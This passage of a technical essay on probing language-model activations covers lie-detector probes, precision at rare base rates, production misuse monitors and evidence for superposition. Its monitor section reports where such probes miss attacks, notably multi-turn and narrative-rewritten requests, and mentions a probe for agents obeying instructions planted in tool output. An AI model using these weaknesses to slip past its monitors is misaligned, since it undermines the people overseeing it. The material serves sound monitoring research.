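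To check whether unnatural text had caused the low scores, von Klinski and colleagues also placed both replies after the ordinary assistant instruction. The ten probes in the study, including a new one of their own, then averaged 0.798, compared with 0.676 after the character's instruction. The score of the probe that relied on "Did you lie?" rose from 0.328 to 0.991.

That new probe is in the last row of the table. Its training data combines the first row's data, in which a user asks for a fact and the reply is true or false, with questions that come with an order to give the wrong answer. For example, the model is told to always answer "No" and is then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" counts as honest even though it disobeys the order. In the original data, every true statement also did what the user asked, so D for obedience was 1. The three formats (statements, negated statements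 and ordered wrong answers) have equal weight, so obedience now accompanies two thirds of the true replies and one third of the false ones, and D falls to ⅓. That reduction was enough for logistic regression. A version without the added topic of chemical symbols did equally well, so the improvement came from the hard examples rather than broader subject matter.

The probe's perfect score on the obedience test is weak evidence that it detects truth, because it was trained on the same conflict. Its results on the characters are better evidence, particularly the 0.980 with separate instructions, where a probe that detected disobedience instead of truth would have no advantage.

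On Google's Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.990 on the obedience test and did as well on two similar tests, for probability and for a character's private beliefs. It still scored only 0.171 when true and false replies followed the same instruction, so it must have been detecting some other correlated feature. The new probe was weakest on fiction. On Gemma 3 27B, it averaged 0.900 when both replies followed the same instruction, but scored 0.693 for the wizard. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models are trained on so much text about such consistent invented worlds that facts about them are entangled with facts about the real one.

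## Probing for rare features

The AUROC scores of the lie detectors in the previous section would stay the same if lies were a thousand times rarer, because AUROC compares one true reply with one false reply at a time. Their precision would fall sharply, as in the first section's example, where it fell from 99% on a balanced test set to 1% in ordinary text.

### From the false-positive rate to precision

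Let π be the base rate, r the probe's recall and f its false-positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), which is the share of tokens without the feature on which it fires. Out of N tokens, πN have the feature and the probe finds rπN of them. The other (1 − π)N tokens produce f(1 − π)N false positives. Precision is the true positives divided by all positives, and N cancels:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

A probe with a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.01 has a precision of 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.005), or about 0.99, on a test set where half the tokens have the feature. If one token in a thousand has the feature, its precision falls to 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.00999), or about 0.09. In a million tokens, that is 950 correct detections and 9,990 false ones.

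| Base rate | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | False-positive rate needed for a precision of one half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.970 | 0.95 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.986 | 0.11 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.990 | 0.0096 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.087 | 0.16 | 0.990 | 0.00095 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0094 | 0.019 | 0.990 | 0.000095 |

Precision is one half when there are as many false positives as true positives, so the last column is f = rπ/(1 − π). To reach that precision at a base rate of one in a thousand, the probe would need a false-positive rate about ten times lower than its current one. A precision of 0.9 would require a rate nine times lower still. F1 also falls as the base rate falls, so F1 scores are not comparable between test sets with different shares of positives.

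A detector that fires at random has a precision equal to the base rate, so a precision of 0.087 at a base rate of 0.001 is 87 times better than chance. This is good evidence that the layer carries information about the feature, even though the precision is low. But more than nine in ten of the probe's detections are false positives, so there is little reason to call its direction a detector for that feature.

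A researcher can use the formula to calculate precision at any base rate from a balanced test set, but only if the negatives resemble those in ordinary text and there are enough of them to measure the false-positive rate, f. With 1,000 negatives, a rate of 0.00095 would produce about one false positive, which is too few to distinguish that rate from one two or three times higher.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the minimum number of negatives for setting a threshold. Suppose the researcher puts the threshold at the highest score among m independent negatives. If a threshold has a true false-positive rate of α, the chance that all m negatives stay below it is (1 − α)^m. To keep this chance at or below δ, the researcher needs

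m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

Bounding the false-positive rate with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) requires 59 negatives for a rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The negatives have to be independent, so ten runs of an AI agent on the same task do not count as ten. On one benchmark of web-browsing agents, Gao had 23 independent negatives and therefore set no threshold, although the probe's AUROC was 0.87.

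### What thresholds, class weights and curves can repair

Raising the threshold lowers both recall and the false-positive rate, and it improves precision only if the false-positive rate falls by a larger factor. This happens, for example, when the scores of both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread. Under that assumption, the probe in the table has class averages about four standard deviations apart. At a base rate of one in a thousand, a higher threshold can then raise its precision from 0.09 to 0.5 while recall drops from 0.95 to 0.79. Raising precision to 0.9 reduces recall to 0.55.

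Real scores often have a worse tail. If one negative in a thousand is a lookalike that scores as high as a real case, and the base rate is also one in a thousand, then lookalikes are as common as real cases and no threshold can raise precision above about one half.

AUROC does little to reveal this because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no one would use. One of Gao's probes predicted whether an agent would follow instructions that an attacker had planted in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Another probe in the same experiment had a threshold set for a 10% false-alarm rate, but its rate on the test data was 18.7%, so the negatives used to set the threshold probably differed from those in the test data.

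Class weights look like a different remedy, but for logistic regression they do almost the same thing as a threshold. The researcher multiplies the loss on positives by a constant c, so that training minimises the average of −[c z log q + (1 − z) log(1 − q)]. Among inputs with identical activations, let t be the share that are positive. The unweighted loss is lowest at q = t, while the weighted loss is lowest where

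q/(1 − q) = c × t/(1 − t)

Weighting positive examples by a factor of c adds log c to the ideal score. If a linear score can match the true odds, weighting changes only the constant b, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold by log c. For example, balancing the classes at a base rate of one in a thousand adds log 999, or about 6.9, and subtracting 6.9 from every score restores realistic probabilities. Otherwise, weighting also changes the probe's direction, which may help or harm, because different examples now dominate the loss. Gurnee and colleagues note that a higher weight on a rare positive class favours recall over precision.

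Weighting cannot replace missing examples. Counting each of ten positives from one newspaper a hundred times adds no examples from other sources. Discarding negatives until the classes are equal in size is probably worse. In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) found that when positives were few on spam and honesty tasks, training with many negatives made better use of them on average than balanced training. A later section covers research on class imbalance with probes on sparse autoencoder latents.

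A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, so it shows losses at strict thresholds that AUROC hides. But its precision values hold only for the base rate of the test set. At a recall of 0.95, the probe in the table has a precision of 0.99 on balanced data but only 0.087 when one example in a thousand is positive. Researchers have to recalculate the curve for the base rate they care about, and even then it does not show which negatives cause the false positives.

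### The neuron for paper titles

Gurnee and colleagues ran into this problem with research papers from arXiv. They probed for tokens in a paper's title and found a single neuron with an F1 above 0.95. The distributions of its activations on title tokens and on other tokens also looked impressive. But in raw counts, fewer than half of the neuron's activations were on title tokens. The rest were on section titles.

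Both results can be true. Suppose, for example, that a million tokens of papers include 1,000 title tokens and 1,500 section-title tokens, and that the neuron fires on all of these and on nothing else. The researcher builds a balanced test set from the 1,000 title tokens and 1,000 other tokens chosen at random.

| | Balanced test set | All the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Title tokens | 1,000 | 1,000 |
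| Section-title tokens | 1.5 on average | 1,500 |
| Other tokens | 998.5 on average | 997,500 |
| Precision | 0.998 | 0.40 |
| F1 | 0.999 | 0.57 |

The neuron's false-positive rate is only 0.0015 because section titles, which count as false positives, are a tiny share of non-title tokens. In a plot that scales both distributions to the same area, section titles would take up 0.15% of the area for non-title tokens and be almost invisible. A plot of raw counts would show 1,000 activations on titles and 1,500 on other tokens.

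Raw counts work well because they start from the activations instead of the inputs. In this example, about one random token in 670 is part of a section title, but three in five random activations are on section titles. A researcher who reads four random activations has a 97% chance of seeing at least one section title, compared with 0.6% for four random tokens.

To prevent the error, the researcher can stratify the negatives, which means sorting them into kinds and sampling enough of each. For paper titles, the kinds might be body text, section titles, captions, author names and references. With 200 tokens of each, the neuron would fire on all 200 section-title tokens and none of the other 800, which is hard to miss. The overall false-positive rate is then the sum

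f = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + …

where s is the share of a kind among all negatives in ordinary text and f is the false-positive rate on that kind. Leaving out the shares would overstate the problem. The plain average over the five kinds is 0.2, more than a hundred times the real rate of 0.0015.

Stratifying the negative examples requires some idea of which ones matter, and Gurnee and colleagues point out that a researcher without that idea will probably sample at random. A sensible approach is to run the probe on ordinary text, read what it fires on, and then make each kind of false positive a separate group in a new test set. This finds confusions that are common among the probe's activations. Ruling out a very rare second meaning takes far more text, as a later section explains.

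### Why rare features tend to share directions

Sampling is one reason to expect trouble with rare features. Another is that networks may store them less cleanly. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues stored features in overlapping directions only when the features were rare. In a version with 20 features and five dimensions, the overlap began with the less important features and spread to the most important as features became rarer. Without the ReLU, the directions never overlapped, however rare the features were.

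Comparing p with p² explains the difference. For two independent features, the chance that exactly one is present grows roughly with p, and the chance that both are present is p². If the two share one dimension, as in the first section's table, a ReLU decoder makes errors only when both are present, and its total mean squared error is 2p². Giving the dimension to only one feature instead, and always predicting the average, p, for the other, results in an error of p(1 − p).

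Sharing is better if 2p² < p(1 − p), or p < 1/3. For features present one time in a hundred, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.0099 without, a factor of about 50. At one time in a thousand, the factor is about 500. If errors on one feature matter ten times as much as errors on the other, sharing is better only if p < 1/12. This fits the order in which the toy network's features began to overlap.

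A linear decoder also makes errors when only one feature is present. Its total error is p(1 − p), half of the two features' combined variance. Storing one feature and ignoring the other gives the same error, so rarity gives no advantage.

It is less certain whether language models follow the same rule. In the Pythia models, Gurnee and colleagues found that compound terms such as "social security" shared neurons with many unrelated phrases, while French and other broad contexts seemed to have neurons of their own. This fits the rule, but rarity may not fully explain it. Features for different two-word phrases are never active at the same time, so they can share neurons without interfering, however common the phrases are.

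The argument applies to the network's total error and is less reassuring about a probe's precision. If a probe's threshold is too low to reject an overlapping feature when that feature appears alone, the probe gives a false positive nearly every time the feature is present. False positives and true positives are both proportional to p, so making all the features rarer does not improve precision. With m overlapping features, each as common as the probed one, precision is about 1/(1 + m).

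Raising the threshold can remove all false positives except those that need two overlapping features at once. In the earlier example of three directions in a plane, features 2 and 3 together look exactly like feature 1. If each feature is present on one token in a thousand, this happens about once for every thousand real cases. But many features may overlap with the probed direction. If 46 features each have an overlap of ½ with it, they form 1,035 pairs, and at least two of the 46 are active on about one token in a thousand. False positives are then about as common as real cases, and precision is back to about one half. Correlation between the features makes false positives even more common. If each feature is present with probability p, and one is present in 30% of the cases of another, both are present with probability 0.3p instead of p².

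### Probes as monitors of live traffic

AI companies use probes to detect misuse, which is rare among ordinary requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers tested the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Google drew on the findings for monitors it has since put into its Gemini products.

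The chosen threshold minimises a weighted average of error rates on validation data. False positives on ordinary prompts have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false positives on harmless security questions 2. The validation data contained no harmless security questions, so that last weight affected the test score but not the threshold.

These weights imply a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. The expected loss per prompt is (1 − π) × f × the loss from a false alarm, plus π × (1 − r) × the loss from a miss. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, weights of 50 and 5 would mean that a miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The table shows the error rates of the probe design that Kramár and colleagues selected, with these weights and with a lower weight of 1 on missed attacks.

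| Test data | Error | Weight of 5 on misses | Weight of 1 on misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary short prompts | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| Ordinary very long prompts | False alarm | 1.23% | 0.37% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarm | 6.71% | 2.01% |
| Harmless security conversations | False alarm | 11.48% | 1.64% |
| Short attacks | Miss | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Attacks within very long prompts | Miss | 3.03% | 9.96% |
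| Attacks over several turns | Miss | 26.25% | 39.38% |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks | Miss | 2.41% | 7.67% |
| Attacks rewritten as narratives | Miss | 42.46% | 69.61% |

At a base rate of one attack in 10,000 and with the miss rates for short attacks, precision would be about 1.3% with the first set of weights and 3.8% with the second, even though the false-alarm rates on ordinary short prompts look low. With both sets of weights, the false-alarm rate on harmless security questions is about ten times the rate on ordinary prompts. A single average over all negatives would hide this difference.

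A monitor that raises an alarm at any suspicious token is also more likely to raise a false one in a longer text. If each of n independent checks has a false-positive rate of f, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Gao calculates that a rate of 5% becomes 40% after ten checks. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real increase is slower, but it still appears in the Gemini results. A linear probe whose scores were averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts. Taking the highest value of a running average instead reduced the misses to 1.7%, but the probe then flagged 13.6% of harmless very long prompts, compared with 1% of short ones. The design in the table averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest result.

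A second check can raise precision much more than a better threshold. Rearranging the formula for precision gives

precision / (1 − precision) = (r/f) × π/(1 − π)

A second classifier whose errors are independent of the first's multiplies the right side by its own r/f. At a base rate of one in a thousand, adding a second check raises precision from 0.09 to 0.90 if each check has a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.01. Recall falls only to 0.90, and about 1% of the data needs the second check. The gain is smaller if both classifiers wrongly flag the same lookalikes. Kramár and colleagues got their lowest error by passing uncertain cases, less than a tenth of prompts, to a language model, though the margins of error were wide.

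*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, describes an Anthropic system in which a linear probe screens every exchange for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and passes suspicious ones to a second classifier. The probe's scores correlated less with the second classifier's scores than the scores of two separate language-model classifiers did with each other, so the two stages make partly different errors. To compare classifiers, the researchers set each classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Setting the threshold this way requires only ordinary conversations, not examples of attacks.

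Cunningham and colleagues then ran the full system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 1, 2025, without letting it block any exchanges. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%, or fewer than one in a hundred of the escalated exchanges. Since false positives are included in that 0.05%, the false-positive rate cannot be much higher. Precision, however, also depends on how common harmful exchanges are. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught them all, precision would be 20%, and at one in a million it would be 0.2%. They do not report how many of the flagged exchanges were harmful.

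The company Reflection AI also sets its thresholds from harmless data. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small recurrent network on the activations of Reflection AI's model Beam. They chose one threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless agent sessions in the validation data, and a stricter one to flag at most 1%. On the test set, the looser threshold caught 94.1% of harmful sessions and flagged 5.44% of harmless ones, while the stricter one caught 80.2% and flagged 0.98%. About 45% of the test sessions were harmful, which gives the looser threshold a precision of 93%. If one session in a thousand were harmful, the same rates would give a precision of 1.7% with the looser threshold and 7.6% with the stricter one.

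These figures depend on which harmless sessions the monitor is tested on. At the looser threshold, it flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, 6.9% of harmless sessions from deployment data, and about 19% of harmless sessions from a supplier of attack data. The last figure is imprecise. If one session in a thousand were harmful, a false-positive rate of 0.56% with the same recall would give a precision of about 14% instead of 1.7%.

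Labelling errors can also distort a probe's measured performance. The monitor flagged 21% of the segments labelled harmless within harmful sessions, compared with 0.8% of segments in entirely harmless sessions. When Alfano and colleagues read some of the flagged segments from harmful sessions, many appeared to contain harmful content that the language model that labelled them had missed. Such errors matter most when the feature is rare. If one negative in a thousand is a mislabelled positive, a perfect probe would appear to have a precision of one half at a base rate of one in a thousand.

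## Telling superposition from a union or a conjunction of features

A monitor only has to detect its target, so it can use every activation in a layer. A researcher who wants to know how the network represents a feature learns more from a probe limited to a few neurons. If one neuron is enough, the feature may have a dedicated neuron. If the probe needs several, the network may store the feature in superposition, but the researcher's label could instead describe a union of narrower features or a conjunction of broader ones.

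### How k-sparse probing works

The hard part of training a k-sparse probe is choosing its k neurons. A layer of the smallest Pythia model has 2,048 neurons, which form about 1.4 billion different sets of three. Finding the best set is an NP-hard problem, so no known method solves every case quickly. Gurnee and colleagues therefore work in stages:

1. For each neuron, calculate how much its average activation differs between positives and negatives, and keep the 1,024 neurons with the largest difference.
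2. Select k of these neurons.
3. Train a new logistic regression on those k neurons alone.
4. Score it on held-out examples, repeat for other values of k, and plot F1 against k.

The simplest way to carry out step 2 is to rank the neurons by a score and take the top k. The score can again be the mean difference, or it can be the mutual information between the neuron and the label, which also captures relationships that don't show up in the averages. It can also be the size of the neuron's weight in a probe trained on all the neurons with an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the absolute weights to the loss and drives many of them to exactly zero.

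Adaptive thresholding trains a probe on many neurons, keeps the k neurons with the largest weights, retrains on them, and repeats this with smaller k, for example from 256 down to 1. Optimal search uses a solver that can prove it has found the best set. It is slow, so Gurnee and colleagues ran it on only the 50 neurons with the largest mean difference, with a one-minute limit that it often reached at larger k.

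The table shows the F1 scores of five selection methods, averaged over models and features, with the best layer for each.

| Selection method | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 8 | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.863 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Weights under an L1 penalty | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
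| Optimal search | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The fast methods do almost as well as the slow ones. Ranking by L1 weights is slightly worse for a single neuron and slightly better for eight, probably because the weights reflect what each neuron adds to the others. Ranking by mean difference scores each neuron separately, so it can pick several that carry the same information.

Even for random neurons, the score rises from 0.573 to 0.755 as k grows from one to eight. A rising curve is therefore weak evidence of how the network represents the feature, unless it rises differently from the curve for random neurons.

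The filter in step 1 can also discard a useful neuron. Suppose neuron A has the activation f₁ + f₂ and neuron B has the activation f₂, and feature 2 is equally common in both classes. B then has the same average in both classes and fails the filter, even though A − B gives f₁ exactly. Optimal search cannot recover B either, because it only runs on neurons that passed the filter.

Probes that use only a few neurons never score well on some features. When Gurnee and colleagues probed for false statements, sparse probes did poorly, and accuracy kept improving until it reached 90% at about 1,024 neurons. They suspect this probe detected signs of confusion after an unexpected word rather than falsehood.

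### Three explanations for the same curve

If a probe scores poorly with one neuron and well with three, the probed feature could be in superposition, with its direction spread over three polysemantic neurons. Gurnee and colleagues warn against assuming this, because the feature could also be a union or a conjunction of features that each have their own neuron. For example, is_athlete could be a union of features for footballers, baseball players and basketball players, and is_living_female_soccer_player could be a conjunction of features for being alive, being female and playing soccer.

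An invented example shows that the curve of F1 against k can be identical for superposition, a union and a conjunction. The dataset has 300 positives and 1,500 negatives, and each of the three neurons either fires or doesn't. The table counts the examples by how many neurons fire.

| Neurons that fire | Union: positives | Union: negatives | Conjunction: positives | Conjunction: negatives | Superposition: positives | Superposition: negatives |
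| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 1,500 | 0 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Exactly one | 300 | 0 | 0 | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Exactly two | 0 | 0 | 0 | 450 | 0 | 450 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 | 0 |

In the union, each neuron fires on 100 of the 300 positives and no negatives, so one neuron has a precision of 1, a recall of ⅓ and an F1 of 0.5. In the other two cases, each neuron fires on all 300 positives and on 600 negatives, so precision is ⅓, recall is 1 and F1 is again 0.5. In all three cases, F1 is 0.8 with two neurons and 1 with three. This assumes that training gives the two classes equal total weight, as Gurnee and colleagues did. Precision and recall distinguish the union from the other two cases here, and the next section discusses how far to trust them.

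A more direct test is whether the neurons activate together on the positives. If the probed feature is a union, a typical positive activates one of the neurons, because most athletes play one sport. If it is a conjunction or is in superposition, a positive activates all of them. The test needs positives from every part of the union, because in a dataset of only basketball players, one neuron would be enough and the union would not be detected. A positive that belongs to two parts, such as an athlete who played both football and baseball, should activate two neurons.

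Co-activation cannot distinguish the conjunction from superposition, because their columns in the table are identical. They differ in the negative examples on which only one neuron fires. The next table sorts those 900 examples for the soccer-player feature and for a second probed feature, the phrase "social security". Its contents are also invented.

| Neuron firing alone | Conjunction (living female soccer players) | Superposition ("social security") |
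| --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron 1 | 300 living men who don't play soccer | 140 × "credit card", 100 German adjectives, 60 file paths |
| Neuron 2 | 300 dead women who never played soccer | 120 × "side effects", 110 Danish surnames, 70 chess moves |
| Neuron 3 | 300 dead men who played soccer | 130 × "living room", 90 chemical formulas, 80 dates |

In the conjunction, each neuron has its own meaning, and the three meanings together define the probed feature. A researcher can check this on new data by replacing a living female soccer player with a living male one, which should silence neuron 2 and leave the other two firing. In superposition, what each neuron does alone is unrelated to social security, and no such replacement has a predictable effect. A later section covers how to decide whether the inputs that activate a neuron are unrelated.

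A network can also combine conjunction with superposition. Olah gives an example of a code in which neurons A and B together mean "green" and D and E together mean "square". A green square activates all four. Each of these neurons has several meanings on its own, so a researcher who looked only at single neurons would find superposition but miss the conjunctions within pairs. To avoid this, the researcher can run the same test on small groups of neurons.

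A curve that never rises does not rule out superposition, because activations can contain concepts that no weighted sum reads well. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained linear probes on the true values of artificial concepts. With 10,000 concepts in superposition, the probes scored below 0.1 on a measure of how well they recovered individual concepts, where 1 is perfect. A non-linear method that was given the true directions and searched for the few active concepts behind each activation scored at least 0.83.

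### The "social security" neurons

The best-known evidence for superposition in language models comes from compound words. The phrase "social security" is two tokens, and its meaning is hard to guess from either token alone, so the network has to recognise the pair. There are far more such phrases than neurons. Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 of them, including "prime factors" and "blood pressure". They dropped pairs in which one word predicted the other more than 30% of the time. For each phrase, they collected 2,000 short passages that ended with it, 4,000 that ended with its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 that ended with its second word preceded by a different word. The probes read the activations at the last token.

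Many single neurons separated a phrase almost perfectly from the negatives, which were all pairs that shared a word with the phrase. On ordinary text, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Judged by the curve alone, the phrases seemed to have dedicated neurons because the negatives included no unrelated phrases.

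Gurnee and colleagues picked three neurons from one layer to study the phrase "social security". Each fired on the phrase and mostly stayed silent when only one of the two words was present. This rules out the most obvious conjunction, in which one neuron detects "social" and another detects "security". Each neuron also fired on other inputs, in some cases more strongly than on "social security", so no threshold on a single neuron could isolate the phrase. The sum of the three neurons' activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed.

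Adding the neurons' activations singles out the phrase because the neurons all respond to it but share few other triggers. Suppose every phrase activates three neurons with a value of 1, and any two phrases have at most one neuron in common. The neurons for "social security" then add up to 3 on that phrase and to at most 1 on any other, because only one two-word phrase can end at a given token. A layer of 2,048 neurons could represent almost 700,000 phrases this way, with each neuron responding to about 1,000 of them. Real activations are less tidy, but this example shows why phrases suit superposition so well.

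*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) extends the test to 1,500 phrases, with the same two kinds of negatives. It measures the probe's AUROC on held-out examples and, to address the weakness of the original dataset, also counts how many of the ten inputs from ordinary web text that activate a unit most strongly contain the phrase. A neuron for "prime factors" that also responds to "International Coven" could have a perfect AUROC and still score badly on the second measure. The 1,500 phrases are those whose words occur together most often relative to chance. This favours pairs in which one word predicts the other, which Gurnee and colleagues had tried to exclude.

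### Athletes and soccer players

Gurnee and colleagues probed Pythia 6.9B with a dataset of 5,000 passages, each ending with the name of an athlete from one of five sports. They found neurons that responded selectively to players of particular sports. An is_athlete probe could add up these neurons, and for most athletes only one of them would fire, as expected for a union of features.

The neurons were broader than their labels, however. Gurnee and colleagues calculated each neuron's average activation for every token in the vocabulary and found that most responded to words about a sport in general, including its players' names. The hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada. In a dataset of people's names, a sum of these neurons would look like an athlete detector, but in ordinary text it would probably also fire on words such as "touchdown" and "Toronto". The feature is_athlete would then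 be both a union and a conjunction, since it requires a person and any one of several sports. Co-activation among the athletes shows only the union, because every positive example is a person.

The living female soccer player is a thought experiment, but Gurnee and colleagues did find single neurons that predicted a person's gender and others that predicted whether the person was alive. They argue that a network would more naturally combine such neurons than store the full description separately. The example assumes that all three neurons are in the same layer. If the neuron for gender is in layer 8 and the one for soccer is in layer 12, a probe on either layer may miss part of the conjunction. They left such cases to future work.

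More recent evidence suggests that combinations of meaningful neurons are common in factual recall. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, although the need to change so many could look like superposition. Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by what they add to the model's output, not by which inputs activate them, so their result does not contradict the finding that early neurons fire on many unrelated phrases.

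### Random bases and the missing count

Three polysemantic neurons whose sum isolates a feature do not prove superposition. As the first section showed, a rotation can make neurons polysemantic even when all feature directions are at right angles. If the network had simply spread its features over the layer in arbitrary directions, sums of neurons would also isolate features better than single neurons do.

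In the test of this possibility described in the first section, single neurons predicted the compound words better than random mixtures of neurons did. Gurnee and colleagues ran the test on layers 1 to 4 of Pythia 1B, choosing candidate neurons by mean difference and averaging the mixtures' results over five random matrices. For most phrases, one to five of the 50 neurons stood out, and the rest still scored well.

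This is good evidence that features do not lie in arbitrary directions, since if they did, neurons would do no better than random mixtures of neurons. But it does not rule out features that are rotated within small groups of neurons. A feature spread evenly over three neurons has an overlap of about 0.58 with each of them, compared with about 0.01 with a typical random direction among the layer's 8,192 neurons. With such features, neurons would beat random mixtures by a wide margin even if the layer had fewer features than neurons.

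Gurnee and colleagues think the test understates how well features align with neurons. The task was easy because the probe only had to reject pairs that shared a word with the phrase, and the surrounding text probably contained other clues that helped the random mixtures.

They also repeated the comparison with several neurons at a time, measuring logistic loss instead of F1 because the loss keeps falling after F1 is close to 1. The loss fell steadily as the number of neurons, k, grew, and then abruptly stopped falling. They suggest that this point may indicate how many neurons the network uses for a phrase, which could be more than the few needed for a near-perfect F1. Additional neurons widen the gap between the phrase and its nearest competitor, which would help later layers.

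The main limit is that Gurnee and colleagues examined only 21 phrases in layers of 8,192 neurons, whereas conclusive proof would require identifying more features than neurons. They also argue that models have more features to represent than they have neurons. GPT-3, for example, has about five million neurons and probably stores information about more people than that. This is plausible, but it counts every person as a separate feature. A network that represented people by combinations of shared features, such as occupation and nationality, would need far fewer features, although it would still have to recognise each name.

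The model's weights provide some indirect support. Suppose n features, of which only one is present at a time, have directions spaced evenly around a circle in two dimensions, and a ReLU has to recover each of them exactly. If θ = 360°/n is the angle between neighbours and α is the length of each direction, the feature that is present gives a reading of α² along its own direction and α² cos θ along its neighbour's. The constant b has to bring the neighbour's reading down to 0 and leave the correct one at 1, so

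α² = 1/(1 − cos θ) and b = −α² cos θ

Five features need directions of length 1.2 and a constant of −0.45, while 20 need a length of 4.5 and a constant of −19.4. Packing in more features therefore requires larger weights and more negative constants. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in the early layers of all seven models and conclude that the first quarter of the layers use much more superposition than the rest. They acknowledge that the calculation describes storage in a small space, not computation by neurons, and that something else could have caused the pattern.

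### Different methods select different neurons

The tests so far start from a fixed set of selected neurons, but another method or another sample of the same data might select different ones. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, studied this problem in two multilingual models, mainly M-BERT. They probed for grammatical properties such as tense and gender in nine languages and three layers, 156 combinations in all. Their "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of a layer's output rather than units inside the MLP.

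The study compared three rankings of neurons. The first used the weights of a linear classifier. The second added neurons one at a time, according to how much each improved a classifier that assumes activations are normally distributed. The third used the difference between class means, with no classifier. For grammatical number, the mean-difference rankings for Spanish and French shared 70 of their top 100 neurons, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Every combination of the three rankings agreed more than chance would predict, but the rankings were far from identical.

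Antverg and Belinkov mainly criticise researchers for often judging a ranking of neurons by the accuracy of the classifier that produced it, since a good classifier can make up for a bad ranking. To separate the effects of the ranking and the classifier, they paired every ranking with both classifiers and added random and reversed rankings. In about half of the 156 combinations, one classifier using random or deliberately bad neurons outperformed the other using its own best neurons. The classifier based on normal distributions often did well because it memorised which words had which label, and it failed when its assumption about the distributions was wrong.

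The linear classifier also did better with small sets of neurons chosen by the other classifier's ranking than with sets chosen by its own. Its weights describe each neuron's contribution when all 768 are available, so they are a poor guide to which five work best alone. Gurnee and colleagues avoid part of the problem by retraining the same kind of classifier on each selected set. In their comparison, the best selection methods had nearly equal scores, as one would expect if a layer contained many different sets of neurons that predict a feature about equally well.

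### Correlated neurons and the "hallucination neurons"

When neurons are correlated, it is partly arbitrary which ones a probe with an L1 penalty gives weight to. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and the probe needs a total weight of 2 on them. The weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) give the same predictions and the same L1 penalty of 2. If the neurons are only nearly identical, chance variation in the training sample decides which one keeps its weight. An L2 penalty, which is the sum of the squared weights, is 4 for (2, 0) and (0, 2) but 2 for (1, 1), so it splits the weight evenly.

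This matters for a prominent claim about hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes with an L1 penalty on six language models to predict whether an answer to a trivia question was correct. The inputs were each neuron's share of its layer's output while the model wrote the answer. The probes selected fewer than one neuron in a thousand. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, about 35 of 348,160 neurons predicted false answers with 76.9% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

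The selected neurons beat random ones in nearly every test, including on biomedical questions. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on questions about things that don't exist, where the selected neurons were 43.1% accurate and random ones 50.6%. The comparison shows that the selected neurons are informative, but a different set chosen with equal care might have done just as well.

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) examined this in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. They used stricter labels, keeping only questions that the model got right in all ten attempts or wrong in all ten. The probes again predicted hallucinations. For Gemma 3 4B, the AUROC was 0.811 on general trivia (TriviaQA), 0.974 on biomedical questions (BioASQ) and 0.628 on questions from web searches (NQ-Open). The table shows how stable the selection was in that model.

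| Questions | Neurons selected | Selected neurons with a close correlate outside the set | Average overlap between resamples | Share also chosen under an L2 penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

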